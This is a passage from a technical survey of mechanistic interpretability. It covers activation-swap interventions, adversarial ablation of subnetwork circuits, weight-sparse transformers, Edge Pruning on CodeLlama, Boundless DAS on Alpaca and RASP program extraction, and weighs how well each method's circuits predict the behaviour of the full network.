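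The strongest evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use the MLP direction comes from swapping all the MLP's hidden activations. If this MLP passed on the positions of the names, the swap should pass them on too. Instead, it slightly increased the network's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues consider the alternative that the MLP contains two opposite signals that normally cancel, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

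### Activations outside their normal range

Any swap can create activations that the network never produces by itself, and dormant directions are one example of this problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares natural activations with altered ones for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, the version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. In all three, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

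Swapping coordinates between natural activations unavoidably produces some unnatural ones. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt2$ from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside almost any natural region, the exception being a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

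Leaving the natural region is often harmless, for instance if the next weights map the change to zero. It causes trouble when it activates something that was previously inactive. In one small constructed network, a score above zero means class A, and class B always scores zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its score to 0.5. All of that increase comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the intervention doesn't show what separates the classes, although it appears to.

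A test may also miss the damage if it leaves out the contexts where the damage appears. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activations still lead to class A in most contexts. But when a separate context signal is moderately strong, they produce class C, which a signal of that strength wouldn't normally cause.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each altered activation vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended variable values. In the two-activation example above, the swap gives $(0,1)$, while the natural vector with the concept present is $(1,0)$. Moving the result towards $(1,0)$ removes the effect on the output, which shows that the direction is false.

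In a Boundless DAS experiment with a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. This suggests that the original result didn't depend entirely on unusual activations. In synthetic tests, a version of the term also helped the learned directions work on classes outside the training set.

Reducing the distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a small change can switch on a silent unit. The term also penalises both harmless and harmful differences. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart, partly because whether a difference is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming about the network.

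### Removing parts in the worst combination

Mask searches usually remove everything outside the circuit at once and check that the output survives. If two parts outside an IOI circuit add +5 and −5 to the right name's logit, their contributions cancel, so this check can miss them.

| +5 part | −5 part | Change from the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Kept | −5 |
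| Kept | Removed | +5 |

Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right name's logit lead over the wrong name's, and another part subtracts 5. A search with a size penalty will drop both, and its faithfulness score won't change. But removing only one of them would have a large effect. In GPT-2 small, the right name's logit is usually about 3.6 above the wrong one's, so removing only the part that adds 5 would typically make the network prefer the wrong name.

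Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts as important. They tested ordinary mask searches using the weight subcomponents from adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they had already trained to withstand such combinations.

For each test they chose one prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost". They held the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for that prediction alone, with a penalty for each subcomponent kept. The ordinary search used these values directly as masks. In the adversarial search, the model also had to predict the word when the unneeded subcomponents had random strengths, and when those strengths were adjusted by four steps of gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

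| Next token | Probability in the full model | Kept by the ordinary search | Kept by the adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| The closing bracket in `< u , v >` | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six subcomponents for "her" failed under an attack that could partly restore the removed subcomponents, with the probability of "her" falling below 0.0005. Without the attack, they had raised it from 0.586 to 0.895, and they also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". The 150 subcomponents from the adversarial search still gave 0.443 under the same kind of attack. A search that used random strengths but no adversary didn't produce a robust set. It kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability again fell below 0.0005 under attack.

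The ordinary search had chosen relevant parts. Its six subcomponents were almost exactly the ones on the two strongest routes through the larger set. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress routes that would predict other words. That suppression isn't needed when those routes are removed.

The 14 subcomponents for the closing bracket also failed completely under attack. On the same prompt, removing the selected output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-subcomponent set lowered it to 0.021 under attack, but with ordinary masks it stayed at about 1. The ordinary test therefore failed to show that these clearly important subcomponents mattered.

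### How far the doubt extends

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any subnetwork search that doesn't use adversarial ablation, which would include much of the published work. Hadad and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers give some independent support, since many circuits found with zero or mean ablation failed once the removed parts could take other values.

The language-model evidence, however, comes from only a few short prompts and one model with 67 million parameters. The searches also rewarded a high probability for one word instead of matching the model's full output, so a search can raise its score by dropping anything that supports other answers. Even the adversarial set for "her" gave the word a probability of 1.000 without an attack, so it too failed to reproduce the model's uncertainty. Edge Pruning matches the full distribution, which reduces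 the incentive to discard competing routes.

The difference in size is also partly due to the settings. The ordinary search penalised each subcomponent more strongly than the adversarial search did, by a factor of about 11 for "her", 20 for "his" and only 2 for the bracket. The bracket result of 14 against 158 is therefore a fairer comparison. The different penalties don't explain why the small sets failed under attack, but they make it hard to say how many subcomponents an ordinary search would miss with equal settings.

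The full decomposition isn't robust to stronger attacks either. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model after attacks of different lengths on the decomposition's supposedly unneeded subcomponents.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer attacks make the model much worse than random guessing. The pruning tests used only four steps, so a longer attack might also break the sets of 150 and 158 subcomponents. No particular number of steps separates a true mechanism from a false one.

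Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone might actually want to perform on it. Complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects. By their standard, six subcomponents may be enough to show one way of producing "her", but they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed other parts of the model.

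Bushnaq and colleagues didn't attack any previously published circuit. Edge Pruning's circuits would be a natural first target, because each removed edge can already carry any blend of its real and counterfactual values. Gradient ascent could search for the most damaging blend while the circuit stayed fixed.

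## Cases in which people read the circuit that was found

Circuits that fail under a worst-case attack can still be useful if people can read them and learn something about the intact network. The best evidence that people have learned something is a correct prediction about something the search didn't optimise for. Reproducing the network's answers on the original task is weaker evidence, because most searches optimise for that.

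### Transformers that are easier to read

Gao and colleagues made circuits easier to read by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. The models resemble GPT-2, usually have eight layers, and were trained on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero. The matrices start dense, and the number of weights kept falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, so the circuits are much more detailed than ones made of whole attention heads.

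The researchers used 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". They took a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well, and searched each for the smallest circuits that reached a given loss on the tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

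A small circuit can still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three of them by hand. The simplest decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
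2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

In this account, the head's query carries no information and could be a constant. Fixing it at a constant across all the training text raised the loss only 18% as much as setting it to zero did, which supports the account. Some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

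### A circuit that predicted its own failures

The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, a second head causes the model to output two closing brackets.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token, and the threshold is 0.15.

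| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The last two rows are predictions about the whole network, and both came true. The unpruned model closed long nested lists with only one bracket. When Gao and colleagues added a comment with unmatched brackets, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. The errors on long lists also varied with the strength of the channel that stores the average.

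Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they average too. But a small model could lose count in a long list for other reasons, and nobody has identified the corresponding channel in the dense models. Someone might also have guessed without a circuit that long lists would be difficult. The prediction about the comment with stray brackets is more specific and follows directly from the averaging.

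The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

### What the small diagrams leave out

Each circuit took a researcher about a day, which included removing by hand some parts that the search had left in. For the bracket circuit, the researchers also removed a third attention layer, which strengthened the averaged signal, and scaled up the original signal to compensate. They first checked that the layer was redundant. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing it altogether. They warn that such rescaling can hide a part's other functions.

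The nodes in the diagrams also have connections that the diagrams don't show. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think someone who didn't know the task could work out the string circuit, but would have difficulty with the other two.

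A February 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, makes the more basic objection that pruning might find circuits the original model doesn't really contain, because masks can produce good performance even from random weights. The post reports evidence that this happens in weight-sparse models. The search is open to this objection because it rewards correct answers instead of matching the model's own output. The bracket predictions partly answer it, since the errors occurred in the unpruned model and pruning can't have created them. The other two circuits don't have equally direct support.

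Another follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, extends the analysis beyond a single task, because a component can have different functions on different kinds of text. It uses language models to try to explain individual weights automatically across the whole training distribution.

A harder problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the computation needed for training as a limitation, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

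Gao and colleagues tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing four-layer dense model and back. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that distinguished single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on the "while True" task had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and the training rewards agreement between the two models. The results show that the translated changes have the intended effect in the dense model, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one.

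### Shared edges in CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning on a much larger dense model, CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". One prompt contained only an instruction, and the other, a few-shot prompt, contained three worked examples. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, then tested each circuit, and the edges common to both, on both prompts.

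| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit kept less than 0.04% of the edges and was almost as accurate as the full model on its own prompt. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. On their own prompts, the instruction circuit's answer differed from the full model's 10% of the time, and the few-shot circuit's differed about 9% of the time.

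The shared edges make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit, 45% of the few-shot circuit and 35% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the overlap can't be chance. Since the shared edges also do much better than guessing on both prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model handles the two prompts largely through the same mechanism.

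That conclusion needs two further comparisons. Both circuits have to read Boolean expressions and output "True" or "False", so some of the shared edges may do general work that a circuit for an unrelated true-or-false question would also need. The differences are hard to interpret without repeated searches on the same prompt, because Edge Pruning's choice of edges varies with the random start. Some of the edges unique to one CodeLlama circuit may therefore result from the search rather than the prompt.

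Overlap also doesn't explain how the model evaluates an expression. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty interpreting circuits of more than 1,000 edges and examined only a small region. In an expression such as "a or b", one head attends from "or" back to "a". A later head reads the first head's output and attends from "b" back to "or". The same pattern occurs when "a" is itself a long expression in brackets. The researchers suggest that the model guesses the value of the bracketed part so that it can continue, and checks the guess later. They didn't test this. One could test it by changing the guessed value inside the network and checking whether the final answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

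### Testing algorithms in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues began with possible explanations and used Boundless DAS to choose between them. They asked Alpaca to say yes if a price was between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The four algorithms they considered always give the correct answer, so the model's answers alone could not show which one it used.

Swapping activations between inputs can distinguish between the algorithms. Suppose the range is $3.50 to $8.50 and the price is $2.00, so the answer is no. If the model stores whether the price is above the lower limit, copying a "yes" for that variable from another input should change the answer to yes, since $2.00 is below the upper limit. The table shows how often such swaps had the predicted effect, at the best layer and token position.

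| What the model might store | Best swap accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Separate results for the lower and upper limits | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| The range as a single variable | 72% | About 60% |

The results favour the first two algorithms, which are compatible because a model that checks both limits also checks the lower one. The evidence against the other two is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched from the price to the end of the prompt, but the range comes before the price. The model could store the range at those earlier tokens, or in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

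A variable that records only the result of a comparison should not depend on the exact limits or the words used for the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the directions they had learned and changed the prompts.

| Prompt | Alpaca's accuracy on the task | Best swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $5.49 to $8.49, used to learn the directions | 94% | 94% |
| $2.51 to $5.51 | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text added at the start | 84% | 83% |
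| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% |

The first two rows test the lower limit alone, and the last two test both limits. With the new answer words, swaps did worse only near the end of the network, where the model is already preparing to output a particular word. This fits the hypothesis well.

The new prompts also exposed a false result. In the first layer of an untrained model with the same architecture, the search reached up to 69% accuracy, slightly better than the 66% from always choosing the most common answer. This fell to zero in every test with changed prompts. The transfer in Alpaca is therefore much better evidence than the original score.

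But the algorithms are always right, so they can't predict which 15% of Alpaca's answers will be wrong. Wu and colleagues also left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because the model made errors on them. The best swap accuracy was still 71% on inputs that Alpaca got wrong. They take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, their explanation doesn't cover the cause of the errors.

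### From transformers to short programs

Huang and colleagues extracted complete programs by rewriting small transformers in a version of RASP and pruning the result. They trained the transformers on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each task, they trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the one that did best on the longer inputs.

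Earlier theoretical work suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. If trained networks use such programs, the ones that generalise should be easier to rewrite as programs.

| Type of task | Tasks with a network that generalised | Rewritten | Tasks without one | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

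The pattern agrees with the prediction. The way Huang and colleagues defined success could partly explain the three failures in each row. A program had to match the network on long inputs, where a network that doesn't generalise may behave erratically. So they also tried matching only the training lengths, and could then rewrite some of these networks but not others. The five failures among networks that did generalise on formal languages may be due to the method, which requires simplifying the network's normalisation layers.

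A rewrite counted as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. They agreed on an input only if they made the same prediction at every scored position, so a single difference in a long sequence counted as disagreement. Among the programs that passed, the researchers chose the shortest.

On the task of finding the most common letter in a string, a one-layer network translated directly into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which counts the letters and chooses the most frequent.

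Another program copies strings in which no token repeats. Suppose the string is "c a d b" and the network has just copied "a". The program has labelled each token in the original string with the token before it, so "d" has the label "a". It finds the token with that label and outputs "d". Theorists had already proposed this algorithm, and the search recovered it from a trained network without being given it. The program also implies that repeated tokens should cause trouble, because two positions would then have the same label, but random strings without repeats can't test this.

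One of the formal languages consists of balanced brackets nested up to four deep. As in the circuit of Gao and colleagues, the network averages over the tokens so far, but the extracted program compares the averages with the frequency of the marker that starts every input. After the marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the frequencies are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The depth is

$$\frac{3/5-1/5}{1/5}=2.$$

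In a longer input at the same depth, the difference and the marker's frequency shrink by the same factor, so the result stays at 2. The program therefore explains why this network handles long inputs, while the Python model fails on long lists. But Huang and colleagues knew that the network generalised before they extracted the program, so they did not predict this result from it.

### Predictions and the choice of cases

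| Case | Prediction beyond the original fit | What the search or check reproduced | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket circuit | Errors on long lists and after stray brackets | Correct closing brackets | One of three circuits that looked simple |
| String circuit | Changing a channel should affect a linked dense model | Correct closing quotation marks | One of three circuits that looked simple |
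| CodeLlama | None from the reading of the two heads | Most answers for both prompts | One task with two kinds of prompt |
| Alpaca | Swaps should work with new limits, added text and new answer words | Effects of swaps on similar prompts | A task the model usually got right, without the hardest ranges |
| Extracted programs | Networks that generalise should have short programs | At least 90% of outputs on random inputs | The best network for each task |

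The bracket circuit best explained ordinary behaviour, because it revealed inputs on which the intact network would go wrong. The Alpaca predictions are more systematic, but they concern what happens when someone swaps activations, so they wouldn't help a person who can only type prompts find the model's mistakes. The advance prediction for the extracted programs was about which networks would have a short program, not what a particular program would do on unusual inputs.

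None of these studies used adversarial ablation, so a circuit may lack parts that suppress other answers in the full network. This matters more for the claim that 653 edges explain most of what CodeLlama does than for the bracket errors, which the researchers checked in the full network.

The choice of cases also limits how far the successes generalise to other circuits. Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three of 20 tasks, and say they fully understood two of them. The simplest-looking circuits are probably the easiest to explain, so these results don't show how many of the other 17 could be understood. Huang and colleagues report failures as well as successes across a whole set of tasks. They succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks for which a network generalised, but each of those networks had learned a single formal task.
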